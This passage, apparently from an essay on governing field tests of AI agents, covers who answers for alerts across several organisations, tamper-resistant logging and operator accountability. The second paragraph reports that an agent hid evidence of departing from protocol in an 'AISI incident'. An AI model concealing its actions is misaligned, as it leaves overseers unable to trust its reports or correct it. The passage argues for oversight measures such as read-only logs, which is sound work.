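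One signature may not be enough when several organisations are involved. In Oralytics, separate teams maintained the algorithm and the program that delivered its decisions, so when participants received blank schedules, both teams had to investigate to find out whose fault it was. They could do this quickly because they had agreed beforehand who would document which problems. If the streaming company rents an agent from a vendor and sends its messages through a third firm, the protocol should likewise name the person who receives each type of alert and the person who can stop the test. All of them should have the authority to make decisions that lose the company money.

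Someone also has to notice the departure, and an agent may hide the evidence, as one did in the AISI incident. Logs should therefore go to a system where the agent has read-only access at most, and preferably one that the operator can't quietly alter either. An outside board could keep a copy and compare it with users' complaints.

Holding the operator responsible deters departures from protocol only if the operator can be found and has something to lose. Universities and large platforms meet both conditions, but an anonymous person who releases an agent to see what happens may not. The people that agent contacts would have no protocol to appeal to and nobody to debrief them.
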